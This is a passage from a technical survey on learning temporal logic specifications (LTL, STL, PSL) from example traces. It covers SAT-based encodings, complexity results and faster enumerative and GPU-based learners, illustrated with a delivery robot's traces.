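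DFAs cannot express a rule that requires as many deliveries as pickups. Someone might want such a rule because G(p → F d) is true of {p}{p}{d}, where one delivery follows two pickups. A DFA has finitely many states, so two different numbers of initial pickups must lead to the same state, and from there the automaton treats both runs alike. One-counter automata add an integer that steps can raise, lower or compare with zero, which is enough for this rule. The learner that Guha and colleagues built for them must be given the counter's value after every prefix of every example, as well as the labels.

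### Thresholds, deadlines and margins

STL works directly on numbers such as battery levels, speeds and temperatures, which LTL can use only after someone has turned them into yes-or-no facts. In *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data Using Efficient Enumerative Techniques*, Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and colleagues (2019) define STL for a signal x that has a real value x(t) at each time t. The simplest formulas compare the signal with a threshold, as in x > 2. Each temporal operator has a time interval, measured from the moment of evaluation. G[0,2](x > 0) means that x stays above 0 for the next two units of time. F[0,1] G[0,2](x > 1) means that, starting at some point within the next unit of time, x stays above 1 for two units.

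A formula of STL also has a robustness value, which measures how clearly a signal satisfies or violates it. The definition follows the structure of the formula:

- x > c has robustness x(t) − c, and x < c has c − x(t).
- Negation reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of its two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- G takes the lowest value in its interval, and F takes the highest.

A positive result means that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative one that it violates it. Suppose the robot's battery reads 80, 55, 30, 25 and 60 percent at minutes 0 to 4, and treat these five readings as the whole signal b. The rule G[0,2](b < 40 → F[0,2](b > 50)) means that whenever the battery is below 40 in the first two minutes, it is above 50 within two minutes. An implication is an "or" with its left side negated, which gives these values:

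| Minute | b | not (b < 40) | F[0,2](b > 50) | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 1 | 55 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

The lowest value in the last column is 10, so the robot satisfies the rule and would still satisfy it if every reading were off by up to nine points. If the battery had reached only 45 at minute 4, the robustness would be −5.

LTL has no such margin, which is valuable when sensors are noisy. But the margin is measured in the units of the signal. When a formula combines a battery level in percent with a distance in metres, "and" compares five percent with five metres, so the result depends on the choice of units.

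Thresholds also change the learning problem. Mohammadinejad and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many STL formulas of any given length, since any real number can be a threshold. The counting argument for short formulas needs a finite set of candidates, so it doesn't apply directly. One common approach starts from formulas with blanks in place of the numbers, such as G[0,τ](x < π), and fits τ and π to the data.

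### Logic programs and decision lists

Inductive logic programming learns rules with variables from examples and background facts. A logic program for the robot could have two rules: a run is bad if the robot picks up some object X at some time T and X has no delivery after T; and X has a delivery after T if the robot delivers X at some time T′ later than T. Because X stands for any object, the program covers any number of objects, and it rejects a run with two pickups and a delivery of only one of them. LTL would need a separate pair of propositions for every object and could not handle an object that was not in the training data. The background facts can also describe the setting, such as which shelves are next to each other, and the learned rules can refer to them. Evelina Lamma and colleagues learned logic-based models from labelled traces in this way in 2007. Lequen's formulas for planning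 agents combine the two approaches by using a temporal logic with variables. The drawbacks of logic programs are a larger search space and a notation in which "has no delivery" means that the program cannot derive one from the recorded facts.

A decision list, which Ronald Rivest introduced in 1987, is a sequence of "if … then" rules with a default at the end. The first rule whose condition is true gives the answer, which need not be yes or no. For example, a list can describe a policy: if the battery is low, go to the charger; otherwise, if carrying an object, go to the delivery point; otherwise, look for an object. A temporal formula classifies whole runs and cannot directly name one action among several or rank exceptions, but a decision list can represent time only through its conditions. For the six traces, one consistent list is: if the last step is a pickup, then negative; otherwise,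 if there is no delivery, then negative; otherwise positive. This list is easy to read but misclassifies {d}{p}{}, where the robot picks up an object after its only delivery and then idles. Long lists are harder to read because each rule applies only when all the conditions above it are false, so a reader cannot understand the tenth rule without the nine before it.

### What nobody recorded

The choice of propositions limits all of these languages, not only LTL. Suppose the robot sometimes drops an object on the way and delivers it broken. If the traces contain only p and d, a good run and a bad run can both appear as {p}{d} with opposite labels, and no description in any language is consistent with both.

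The contradiction is useful because it shows the engineer that a proposition is missing. But long traces with many propositions are seldom identical, so the learner will usually find an accidental difference instead.

With STL, the learner can choose the threshold, but someone must still choose the signals. Similarly, someone must choose the predicates available to a logic program and the conditions available to a decision list.

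A well-chosen proposition can also replace a richer language. Wolper's version of the counting rule requires p at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. If the recording software adds a proposition q that is true at exactly those steps, the plain LTL formula G(q → p), of size four, expresses the rule. So any result that LTL cannot express a rule is relative to a list of propositions. Wolper also considers a logic in which the formula itself can introduce q, with "there is a q such that …", but deciding whether such a formula can be true takes time that grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

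In the counting bound, the number of random traces needed grows slowly with the number of propositions recorded. For formulas of at most five nodes, it is 109 with two propositions, 143 with ten, and 205 with a hundred.

With very few traces, however, the smallest consistent formula may fit only by chance. Suppose the robot's log also contains a hundred irrelevant propositions, each made true or false at the first step of each trace by an independent coin toss. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the three positive traces from the three negative ones at that step, so the chance that at least one does is about 96%. If a proposition q separates them, then either q (size one) or ¬q (size two) is consistent with the traces, and a learner that looks for the smallest consistent formula would return that instead of G(p → F d).

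## Finding a smallest formula with a SAT solver

Testing formulas one at a time soon becomes slow, since two propositions already give about 85 million formulas with at most ten nodes. Neider and Gavran use a SAT solver for the search. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true or false values for the variables of a propositional formula that make the formula true. No known method does this quickly in every case, but solvers can often handle formulas with millions of variables.

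The algorithm turns the question "is there a consistent formula of size n?" into a propositional formula Φₙ. It builds Φ₁ and runs the solver on it, then does the same with Φ₂, Φ₃ and so on until the solver finds a satisfying assignment. It then reads the temporal formula off that assignment.

### Describing an unknown formula

Φₙ describes the syntax DAG of a formula that nobody knows yet. Its nodes have the numbers 1 to n. The root is node n, and every child has a smaller number than its parent. For G(p → F d), node 1 could be p, node 2 d, node 3 the F above d, node 4 the arrow and node 5 the G. Three groups of variables record such a DAG:

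- x(k, λ) means that node k has the label λ, which is a proposition or an operator.
- l(k, j) means that node j is the left child of node k, or its only child.
- r(k, j) means that node j is the right child of node k.

The constraints require every node to have exactly one label, and every node from 2 upwards to have exactly one left child and one right child. Node 1 must be a proposition. For each node k, one long clause, x(k, p) ∨ x(k, d) ∨ x(k, X) ∨ …, ensures that the node has at least one label, and a short clause ¬x(k, λ) ∨ ¬x(k, λ′) for each pair of labels ensures that it has no more than one. Cycles cannot occur because children always have smaller numbers than their parents.

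The encoding also gives a node with a one-place operator a right child, which it ignores, and it ignores both children of a proposition. This keeps the constraints uniform, but many assignments then describe the same formula. G(p → F d) has 32 such assignments, because p can be node 1, 2 or 3 and the ignored children can vary. The constraints also allow nodes that can't be reached from the root, so an assignment for Φₙ may describe a formula with fewer than n nodes. The algorithm still finds a smallest formula if it tries the sizes in increasing order.

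### Connecting the formula to the traces

A fourth group of variables records truth values: y(k, i, u) means that the subformula at node k is true at step i of trace u. These are the same bits as in the table for G(p → F d) in the first section, but here the solver must also work out which subformula each row belongs to. For a finite trace u with T steps, the main constraints are:

- **Proposition.** If x(k, p) is true, then y(k, i, u) is true at every step i that contains p and false at every other step.
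- **Next.** If x(k, X) and l(k, j) are true, then y(k, i, u) equals y(j, i+1, u) for every i below T, and y(k, T, u) is false.
- **Until.** If x(k, U), l(k, j) and r(k, j′) are true, then y(k, i, u) is true exactly if there is a step i′ from i to T at which y(j′, i′, u) is true, and y(j, i″, u) is true at every step i″ from i up to but not including i′.

The other operators work the same way. Finally, Φₙ contains y(n, 1, u) for every positive example u and ¬y(n, 1, v) for every negative example v, so the whole formula must be true at the first step of each positive trace and false at the first step of each negative one.

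Neider and Gavran's own version is for infinite traces uv^ω, of which the computer stores only u and one copy of v. At the last stored step, X therefore refers to the first step of v. Evaluating an until formula may also require continuing from the last stored step to the start of v. For example, {}({p}{d})^ω has three stored steps, and d U p is true at step 3 because step 3 has a delivery and step 4, a copy of step 2, has a pickup.

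The constraint printed in their paper has a mistake. If the second argument of U is true at a step inside the loop, the formula should be true at that step, but the constraint still requires the first argument to be true throughout the loop. It would make p U d false at step 3 of this trace, even though the robot delivers at that step. Roy and colleagues print a correct version.

### Why the result is a smallest formula

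If a formula of size n is consistent with the sample, we can number its nodes, set x, l and r accordingly, and set each y to the truth value it stands for. All the constraints then hold, so Φₙ is satisfiable. Conversely, if the solver finds a satisfying assignment, we can show node by node, starting from node 1, that the constraints force every y to be the true value of its subformula. The formula at node n therefore classifies every trace correctly.

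The long list of differences between traces is always consistent, so the search ends after at most as many rounds as the size of that list. For the robot's six traces, the limit is 17 rounds, and the search ends in round five. The result is a smallest formula because the algorithm reaches round n only after the solver has shown that Φ₁ to Φₙ₋₁ are all unsatisfiable, which means no smaller formula fits.

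### A search with two traces

Take u1 = {p}{d} as the only positive example and v2 = {p}{} as the only negative one, and allow only the labels p, d, X and U. For n = 1, the node must be a proposition, and these are the clauses that matter:

- x(1, p) ∨ x(1, d)
- ¬x(1, p) ∨ y(1, 1, v2), because v2 has a pickup at step 1
- ¬x(1, d) ∨ ¬y(1, 1, u1), because u1 has no delivery at step 1
- y(1, 1, u1), because u1 is positive
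- ¬y(1, 1, v2), because v2 is negative

The second and last clauses rule out p, and the third and fourth rule out d. The first clause is then false, so Φ₁ is unsatisfiable.

For n = 2, the demands on the two traces move to node 2, whose only possible child is node 1. Node 2 cannot be a proposition, for the same reason as before. If it were U, both its arguments would be node 1, and φ U φ means the same as φ, so this fails too. That leaves X. Its constraint for u1 says that y(2, 1, u1) equals y(1, 2, u1), which gives two clauses:

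- ¬x(2, X) ∨ ¬l(2, 1) ∨ ¬y(2, 1, u1) ∨ y(1, 2, u1)
- ¬x(2, X) ∨ ¬l(2, 1) ∨ y(2, 1, u1) ∨ ¬y(1, 2, u1)

Since u1 is positive, y(2, 1, u1) is true, and the first of these clauses forces y(1, 2, u1) to be true, so node 1 must hold at step 2 of u1, where only d holds. The matching clauses for v2 require node 1 to be false at step 2 of v2, and d is false there. The solver returns an assignment in which six of the 18 variables are true: x(1, d), x(2, X), l(2, 1), r(2, 1), y(1, 2, u1) and y(2, 1, u1). The labels and the left child give the formula X d.

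To get another formula, the user adds the clause ¬x(1, d) ∨ ¬x(2, X), which forbids this answer, and runs the solver again. With these four labels, there is no other formula of size two, but if F is also available, the solver finds F d.

### How the encoding grows

If there are L labels and the traces have T steps in total, Φₙ has nL variables for labels, n(n − 1) for children and nT for truth values. The robot's sample has 16 steps, and two propositions and the eight usual operators make ten labels, so Φₙ has 150 variables at n = 5 and 350 at n = 10. For a sample of 1,000 traces with ten steps each, Φₙ has about 100,000 variables at n = 10, nearly all of them for truth values.

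The constraints grow faster than the number of variables. The constraint for U needs a copy for every combination of a node and two possible children, which makes 285 copies at n = 10. In each copy, truth values appear 220 times in the conditions for a ten-step trace and 171,700 times in those for a 100-step trace. Neider and Gavran state that the size of Φₙ grows with the cube of n and the cube of the trace length.

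Defining U recursively avoids the cubic growth in the trace length. φ U ψ is true at a step exactly when ψ is true there, or φ is true there and φ U ψ is true at the next step. Each step needs only its own values and one from the next step. Camacho and McIlraith use this rule for finite traces, and Zhang and colleagues use it for infinite ones. On a loop where φ is always true and ψ never is, every step can count as satisfying φ U ψ because the next one does, so Zhang and colleagues also require ψ to be true at some step still to come.

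The solver can be slow even when the encoding is compact, because it may still have to explore very many combinations. Neider and Gavran tested their program on 192 samples made from common LTL patterns, with ten stored steps in each trace. It often ran out of time on samples with more than about 2,000 stored steps in total, or about 200 traces.

They also offer a faster method that gives up the guarantee of a smallest formula. It runs the SAT search on small subsets of the examples until each pair of one positive and one negative trace has a formula that separates them. A standard algorithm then arranges these formulas in a decision tree, which classifies a trace through a series of yes-or-no questions. With subsets of three positive and three negative traces, the method finished on all 192 samples, taking 21 seconds on average. The results were 1.41 times as large as the smallest formulas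 on average, and about 70% were no larger. Some were four times as large, which matters if people are meant to read them.

### Regular expressions and repeated loops

PSL needs more variables, because a regular expression matches a stretch of a trace and has no truth value at a single step. Roy and colleagues add variables z(k, i, j, u), which mean that the expression at node k matches trace u from step i up to but not including step j. The constraints follow the structure of the expression:

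- A concatenation matches a stretch if some step splits it into two parts, one for each of the two expressions.
- A repetition matches an empty stretch. It also matches a longer one if the repeated expression matches a first part and the repetition matches the rest.
- ρ ↦ φ is true at step i if φ is true at the last step of every non-empty stretch from i that matches ρ.

Further constraints prevent temporal operators from appearing inside a regular expression. In the general encoding, every node has both y and z variables because the solver determines which nodes belong to regular expressions only during the search.

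One copy of a trace's repeating part is enough for plain LTL, but not for PSL. In the trace {}{p}({})^ω, p is true only at step 2, so the formula (tt∘tt)* ↦ p, which requires p at every even step, is false because of step 4. With one copy, only the first three steps are stored, and the formula looks true on those.

Roy and colleagues prove that 2^n + 1 copies of the repeating part v are always enough. An automaton can read the trace and check whether the steps so far match the expression. Inside the loop, what can happen next depends only on the automaton's state and the position in v. With m states and a v of length |v|, there are m·|v| such pairs. A match that ends more than m·|v| steps into the loop must therefore go through one of the pairs twice. Cutting out the steps in between gives an earlier match that ends at the same position in v, where φ has the same truth value. So m copies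 are enough, plus one more because the evaluation may start partway through the loop.

The remaining step is to bound m by 2^n. The proof by Roy and colleagues uses the smallest DFA for the expression, which can have more than 2^n states if n counts repeated parts only once. The result still holds because the cutting argument also works for a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states and needs at most 2^n states.

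Exponentially many copies can be necessary. For example, starting from the expression p and replacing the current expression ρ with ρ∘ρ ten times adds ten nodes, and the result matches exactly 1,024 pickups in a row. The formula in which this expression triggers ¬p is false on the trace ({p})^ω, but the violation does not occur until step 1,024.

This requires many z variables. For a trace with a five-step beginning and a ten-step loop, a search at n = 5 needs 75 y variables and about 283,000 z variables. At n = 10, the same trace needs more than 500 million z variables. Roy and colleagues' program needs fewer because it fixes in advance how many nodes may belong to a regular expression and creates z variables only for those nodes. It tries every possible number of these nodes before raising n.

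In the 2020 evaluation described in the previous section, the PSL learner ran out of time on 38.4% of the samples from LTL patterns, against 24.8% for Neider and Gavran's LTL learner. On the samples from PSL formulas, the figures were 56.2% and 53.6%. Roy and colleagues had expected a larger gap because the PSL encoding is much more complicated. The PSL learner was faster on 25 samples, because it found a smaller formula and so needed fewer rounds. The LTL learner also ran out of time on more than half of the PSL samples, which suggests that the main obstacle was the solver-based search rather than the richer language. Programs that enumerate formulas without a solver are now faster than these 2020 tools.

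### Other solver-based learners

*Exact Synthesis of LTL Properties from Traces* (Riener, 2019) splits the search by the shape of the formula. The algorithm first lists the possible DAGs without operators on them, then runs a separate search for each. Once it has fixed the shape of G(p → F d), for example, the solver no longer needs variables for children and only has to choose labels. The searches are independent, so several processors can share them. Riener reports a 20-fold improvement over the best earlier method. The speedup from using more processors can be more than proportional to their number, which is plausible because a solution for one shape can make the remaining searches unnecessary.

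Camacho and McIlraith's encoding for finite traces describes an alternating automaton, which can follow several branches of a run at once and require all of them to succeed. Neider and Roy call this encoding almost identical to Neider and Gavran's despite that difference, because the automaton has one state for each subformula.

The variables in the two encodings have different meanings, however. Neider and Gavran's encoding fixes the truth value of every subformula at every step. Camacho and McIlraith's variables record only obligations, which are the subformulas that must be true at given steps for the trace to pass. An "and" passes its obligation to both parts, an "or" to at least one of them, and X to the next step. For a negative example, the obligations come from the negation of the formula. The robot's rule is G(¬p ∨ F d), and its negation is F(p ∧ G ¬d), which means some pickup has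 no delivery at that step or later. To reject v2 = {p}{}, the encoding requires v2 to satisfy this negation, which it does because the pickup at step 1 has no delivery.

In the experiments, the learner had to recover known formulas, and a separate program supplied a counterexample after each wrong guess. The number of examples needed grew roughly with the size of the formula, but the running time rose sharply for formulas larger than size eight.

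Other researchers replace the SAT solver with a more specialised one. *SYSLITE* (Arif, Larraz and colleagues, 2020) uses syntax-guided synthesis, in which a solver searches for an expression that follows a given grammar and meets given conditions. Its formulas refer to the past, using operators such as "since". *Towards ILP-based LTLf passive learning* (Ielo, Law and colleagues, 2026) uses answer set programming, which states a problem as facts and rules; a solver then finds the combinations of facts that obey all the rules. For instance, the fact trace(0,1,b) records that b is true at position 1 of trace 0, and recursive rules define when each operator holds. On data from attacks on cellular networks, this method could outperform the SAT-based and related techniques in SYSLITE.

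The introductory example of Ielo and colleagues also shows why it helps to have a program check the formulas. Two normal runs of a conveyor belt start the belt, activate a sensor and then detect a product. Two faulty runs never detect one. As a possible solution, they suggest a formula that requires that, if the belt starts, the sensor stays active until it detects a product and the belt eventually stops. But the sensor is not yet active at the first step of either normal run, so the formula is false for both. The formula F prod_det, "a product is eventually detected", has size two and separates the normal runs from the faulty ones.

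### Requirements from the user

Since variables encode the unknown formula, a user can restrict it by adding clauses. The three single-variable clauses x(n, G), l(n, n−1) and x(n−1, →) force the formula into the form G(… → …). Neider and Gavran point out this possibility, and Camacho and McIlraith suggest it for rules that connect an assumption with a guarantee.

Such a template is of limited help. For the robot's traces u1, u2, v1 and v2, it excludes the wrong rules X F d and F G d, but it allows G(¬d → F d), which fits all four traces and has size five, the same as G(p → F d). On finite traces, G(¬d → F d) means that the run ends with a delivery, just as F G d does. The trace u3 is still needed to rule it out.

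In Texada's templates, a blank can stand only for a proposition. Simon Lutz, Neider and Roy later built LTLSketcher, which accepts sketches whose blanks can also stand for operators or whole subformulas. Zhang and colleagues' ATLAS accepts any condition on the syntax tree that the user can write in first-order logic. It also accepts goals, such as using certain propositions as often as possible. ATLAS translates the conditions and goals into clauses for a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies the required clauses and as many of the optional ones as it can.

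In a faulty run of their program with two processes, each process waits for the other forever. A learner with the template G(… → F …) may return "whenever process 0 waits, it eventually gets back to its first instruction". This excludes the faulty run but is an odd description of the problem. Zhang and colleagues also required the second event to come later in the program's code than the first. ATLAS then returned "whenever process 0 waits, it eventually enters the shared section".

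ATLAS can also repair an existing rule. A robot arm had the specification F green ∧ G ¬red, meaning it must reach the green region and never enter the red one. Its designer also wanted it to visit a blue region and supplied labelled runs. With the goal of keeping as much of the old formula as possible, ATLAS added F blue and left the rest unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues had ATLAS list several rules that must hold at every step of a voting machine's operation. One was that a voter must be in the booth whenever someone selects a candidate, which resembles the main safety rule that experts had written. Another allowed an election official in the booth only at the password stage, a stronger requirement that the experts had left implicit. A user who accepted the first consistent formula would have seen only one of the two.

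They then compared the tools on 138 problems with such requirements, allowing 180 seconds for each. Neider and Gavran's learner cannot take the requirements into account, so it had to list consistent formulas until one met them. They gave LTLSketcher the closest sketch it could express.

| Problems solved | ATLAS | Neider and Gavran's learner | LTLSketcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two processes sharing a resource | 30 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
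| Voting machine | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Repairing a specification | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Weakening a rule that is too strict | 53 of 78 | 30 of 78 | 11 of 78 |

Zhang and colleagues built the problems from their own use cases, which favours ATLAS, but it also did well on ordinary problems without requirements. On 485 such problems from Neider and Gavran's collection, ATLAS took 67 seconds on average, against 97 for the older learner, counting each failure as 180 seconds. Its answers are smallest only up to a maximum number of nodes that the user sets. The user must also know what a good answer looks like and express this in first-order logic, which Zhang and colleagues admit is hard for non-experts.

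## Why the search is hard and how it has been made faster

The SAT-based learners often ran out of time on samples of a few hundred traces, and complexity theory helps to explain why. Complexity theory usually deals with yes-or-no questions, in this case whether a given sample has a consistent formula of size at most a given number B. Finding a smallest consistent formula also answers this question, so learning is at least as hard as answering it.

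For LTL the question is NP-complete. A computer can check in polynomial time whether a proposed formula is correct, meaning that the running time grows at most like some fixed power of the length of the input. But a polynomial-time method for finding a correct formula would also give polynomial-time methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found any.

The claim about checking also needs a proof, because a formula could be exponentially longer than the input. For example, a size limit of 1,024 takes only 11 binary digits to write, but a formula of that size has 1,024 nodes. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, show that this is not a problem for any of the fragments of LTL they study, because whenever a sample has a consistent formula, it also has one whose size is polynomial in the size of the sample.

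### Which combinations of operators are hard

Mascle and colleagues build formulas from X, F, G, ∧ and ∨, without negation or "until", and assume that exactly one proposition is true at each step. The robot's six traces fit this setting if an extra proposition e marks the idle steps. The robot's rule then becomes G(e ∨ F d), which means that at every step the robot is idle or a delivery happens then or later. A learner may be allowed any subset of the five operators, which gives 32 cases.

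| Operators available | Finding a smallest formula |
|---|---|
| X, F and G, or some of them | polynomial |
| ∧ and ∨, or one of them | polynomial |
| G and ∧ | polynomial |
| F and ∨ | polynomial for a fixed number of propositions, otherwise NP-complete |
| X with ∧ or with ∨, and possibly others | NP-complete, even with two propositions |
| F with ∧, or G with ∨, and possibly others | NP-complete, even with three propositions |

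Without ∧ and ∨, every formula that can be true shortens to a chain of X operators followed by q, F q, G q or F G q, where q is any proposition. With three propositions and traces of up to 100 steps, that leaves 1,200 formulas to check. Combining G with ∧ is also easy, because G(φ ∧ ψ) means the same as G φ ∧ G ψ, so nesting them adds nothing. The same is true of F and ∨. But F(p ∧ F d) requires a pickup and a delivery in that order, while F p ∧ F d allows any order, so a learner with F and ∧ has to search through possible orders of events. The robot's rule needs G with ∨, which is also a hard combination.

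### From set cover to formulas

The hardness proof is simplest for formulas built from X and ∧. It uses set cover, which Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. The task in set cover is to choose, from a given collection, the fewest sets that together contain every element. For the elements 1 to 4 and the sets A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}, the best choice is A and C.

The matching sample has one positive trace, {p}{p}{p}{p}. Steps 1, 2 and 3 stand for the sets A, B and C. For each element, the sample has a negative trace with d instead of p at the steps for the sets that contain that element. One more negative trace has d at step 4.

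| Negative trace for | Trace |
|---|---|
| element 1 | {d}{p}{p}{p} |
| element 2 | {d}{d}{p}{p} |
| element 3 | {p}{d}{d}{p} |
| element 4 | {p}{p}{d}{p} |
| step 4 | {p}{p}{p}{d} |

A formula with only X and ∧ can only require certain propositions at certain steps. The positive trace contains no d, so the formula must require p at one or more steps. To exclude the last negative trace, it must test step 4, which takes three X operators and a p. Every other step it tests adds two nodes, an ∧ and a p, because the X operators are already there. To exclude the remaining negative traces, it must test steps whose sets together cover all four elements.

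The smallest formula therefore tests as few steps as possible and gives the smallest cover. In this example it is p ∧ X X(p ∧ X p), which has size eight and tests steps 1, 3 and 4, so the smallest cover is A and C. The same translation works for every set cover problem, so a fast learner would solve all of them quickly.

A learner could still aim for a formula that is nearly the smallest. For X with ∧, Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that always returns a formula less than three times the smallest size. It repeatedly adds a test for the step that excludes the most remaining negative traces. If the last step tested by the smallest formula is L, that formula has at least L nodes, and a formula that tests every step up to L has only 3L − 2 nodes. In the example, steps 1, 2 and 3 each exclude two traces. If the algorithm happens to start with step 2, it tests all four steps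 and returns a formula of size ten.

They also prove that there is a factor slightly above one that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve unless P = NP. The new algorithm disproves the 2021 conference version's claim that the best possible factor for X with ∧ grows with the logarithm of the number of negative traces. For F with ∧, however, the factor does have to grow that way if the number of propositions is unlimited. Automata are even harder to approximate. Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest consistent DFA within any polynomial factor unless P = NP.

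*The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) extends the hardness results to "until" and other two-place operators, and to two richer logics. CTL (Computation Tree Logic) describes systems whose runs can branch, and ATL (Alternating-time Temporal Logic) describes what groups of agents can bring about. In all three logics, learning is NP-complete if a formula may contain any number of two-place operators, whichever of these operators the learner has. Fixing a limit on their number in advance makes learning LTL formulas easy, so the difficulty in LTL comes from joining formulas together. Learning CTL formulas with X remains NP-complete even with such a limit.

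### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-completeness means that any algorithm that always finds a smallest formula will be slow on some samples, unless all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms. Samples from real systems may not be among the slow ones. The traces in the set cover proof are artificial, and nobody has shown that recorded behaviour tends to look like them.

It also does not rule out a fast search for short formulas. An algorithm that tries every formula in order of size takes time proportional to the number and length of the traces, but exponential in the size of the formula. In the robot's language, each extra node multiplies the number of formulas by about seven. People want small formulas anyway, so the important measure in practice is the number of nodes a program can reach before the search becomes too slow.

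Raha and colleagues write that the hardness results explain the difficulties of earlier learners. But later programs solve many of the same kinds of problem far faster, which means that much of the earlier learners' computation was avoidable and that the hardness results can only be part of the explanation.

### Storing formulas as rows of bits

The fastest exhaustive search builds formulas from the bottom up, starting with the propositions, which have size one. It produces the formulas of size k + 1 by applying each one-place operator to every stored formula of size k, and each two-place operator to every pair of stored formulas whose sizes add up to k.

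For each formula, the program stores the rows of bits from the first section, one per trace, which mark the steps where the formula is true. Bathie and colleagues call the rows for the whole sample a characteristic table. The program never evaluates a new formula from scratch, because it can compute the new table from the tables of the parts. The operators ¬, ∧ and ∨ act on each bit separately. For X φ, the program shifts the row of φ one place to the left and adds a 0 at the end. The robot's traces give these rows:

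| Trace | Label | d | F d | X F d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 = {p}{d} | positive | 01 | 11 | 10 |
| u2 = {}{p}{}{d} | positive | 0001 | 1111 | 1110 |
| u3 = {p}{d}{} | positive | 010 | 110 | 100 |
| v1 = {d}{p} | negative | 10 | 10 | 00 |
| v2 = {p}{} | negative | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| v3 = {p}{d}{p} | negative | 010 | 110 | 100 |

The first bit of X F d is wrong only for v3, but that is enough for the program to reject the formula as an answer. The program still keeps the table, which it may use to evaluate a larger formula.

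F can also be computed with shifts. For u2, the row of d is 0001. Combining it with a copy shifted left by one place, using "or", gives 0011. Combining that with a copy shifted left by two places gives 1111, the row of F d. Each round doubles the number of places that a single 1 can fill, so a trace of 64 steps needs six rounds, and a processor can shift a row of 64 bits in a single operation. A similar method works for "until".

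The program also uses the tables to discard redundant formulas. Two formulas are observationally equivalent if they have the same table, as F F d and F d do, and the program keeps only the one it found first, which is never the larger of the two. The search still finds a smallest answer, because the table of a larger formula depends only on the tables of its parts. The formulas p ∧ d and p ∧ ¬p also have the same table on the robot's traces, because the robot never picks up and delivers in the same step in those traces. They mean different things in general, but they classify every trace in this sample the same way.

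This removes a great deal of work on a small sample. Whether a formula is true at a step depends only on that step and those after it. The robot's traces have 16 steps, but some have the same continuation, such as the last steps of u1 and u2, which leaves 12 different situations. The 85 million or so formulas with at most ten nodes can therefore have at most 2¹² = 4,096 different tables.

Comparing tables helps less on larger samples, because more and longer traces make the tables larger, so they take up more memory and are less often identical. Some programs look for redundancy in the formulas instead. The learner by Ghiorzi and colleagues, which Neider and Roy describe, uses logical laws such as the equivalence of ¬F φ and G ¬φ. Such laws save work on every sample, but they miss cases like p ∧ d, where two formulas agree only on the traces in the sample.

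### Searching on a graphics processor

Since the program computes each new table with the same few operations, it can compute many tables at once. *LTL learning on GPUs* (Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger, 2024) introduced the representation with shifts and the first LTL learner for graphics processors, which carry out thousands of simple operations in parallel. In the paper's tests, the learner handled samples with at least 2,048 times as many traces as the best existing learners could, and it was at least 46 times as fast on average. Part of this gain comes from the hardware, because the older programs ran on ordinary processors.

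The faster program can miss a smallest answer because, to save memory, it compares short fingerprints of large tables instead of the tables themselves. Occasionally two different tables have the same fingerprint, and the program discards a formula it needed to build such an answer.

The program also splits samples that are too large to search in one go. It learns a formula for each part and joins the results. Suppose that a program splits the robot's positive traces into {u1, u2} and {u3} and compares each group with all three negative traces. F G d, "the run ends with a delivery", fits the first group. For u3, one of the smallest consistent formulas is X X ¬p, "there is a third step, and it has no pickup". Joining them with "or" gives

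F G d ∨ X X ¬p,

which classifies all six traces correctly. It has size eight, against five for G(p → F d), and it accepts {p}{}{}, where the robot never delivers. Each part of the sample was too small to reveal the rule, and joining the answers could not bring it back.

### Directed formulas

Raha and colleagues' program, Scarlet, runs on an ordinary processor and searches only part of the logic. Its directed formulas describe conditions that a trace must meet in a fixed order. For example, F(p ∧ F X d) requires a pickup and a delivery at a strictly later step. A condition can combine several propositions and their negations, and X operators set the exact or minimum distance between consecutive conditions.

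The fixed order makes these formulas easy to extend. For each formula and trace, Scarlet stores the steps at which the last condition can be met. To add another condition, it only has to check what comes after those steps. In v3 = {p}{d}{p}, it finds pickups at steps 1 and 3, and a delivery only after the first of them. Scarlet also swaps the positive and negative traces, runs the search on them, and negates the formulas it finds, which gives formulas with G and ∨.

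It then joins promising formulas with "and" and "or". Suppose the robot from the first section, which must visit an office and then a waste container, must also keep out of a wet area w. The directed formula F(o ∧ F X c) is true of the positive trace. It excludes a negative trace with the two visits in the wrong order, but not two others in which the robot enters the wet area. G ¬w excludes those two, so the two formulas joined with "and" exclude all three.

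Scarlet chooses which formulas to join by giving each one a score, the number of traces it classifies correctly divided by √size + 1. It takes the five highest-scoring formulas, joins each with all the others, and keeps the results that improve the score. Raha and colleagues chose the square root by trial so that size would not count too heavily against accuracy.

Scarlet is an anytime algorithm. It reports a consistent formula as soon as it finds one and then looks for smaller ones, so a user who stops it early often still gets a formula. A SAT-based search for a smallest formula returns no formula until it finishes.

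However, Scarlet has no "until" and cannot put F inside G, so it can never return G(p → F d). For the robot's traces it could return

F X d ∧ G(¬d ∨ G ¬p),

The description "some delivery comes after the first step, and no pickup comes after a delivery" is consistent with the sample but rejects {p}{d}{p}{d}, where the robot delivers both objects. This gap is serious because response properties are among the most common rules in practice.

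Scarlet's guarantees are also limited. Bathie and colleagues state that its final answer is the smallest in its fragment, but Raha and colleagues do not prove this. They prove that the algorithm finds a consistent formula if one exists without F and G nested in each other, but their proof covers only a version that joins all formulas instead of the best five. They also tried joining formulas with a decision tree, which is guaranteed to end with a consistent formula, but they judged the results too large to be useful as explanations.

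### Bolt and Boolean Set Cover

Bolt, a program by Bathie and colleagues, combines the bottom-up search with Scarlet's idea of joining formulas. It searches all LTLf formulas up to size eight. Beyond that there are too many, so Bolt stops adding temporal operators and only uses "and" and "or" to join the formulas it already has.

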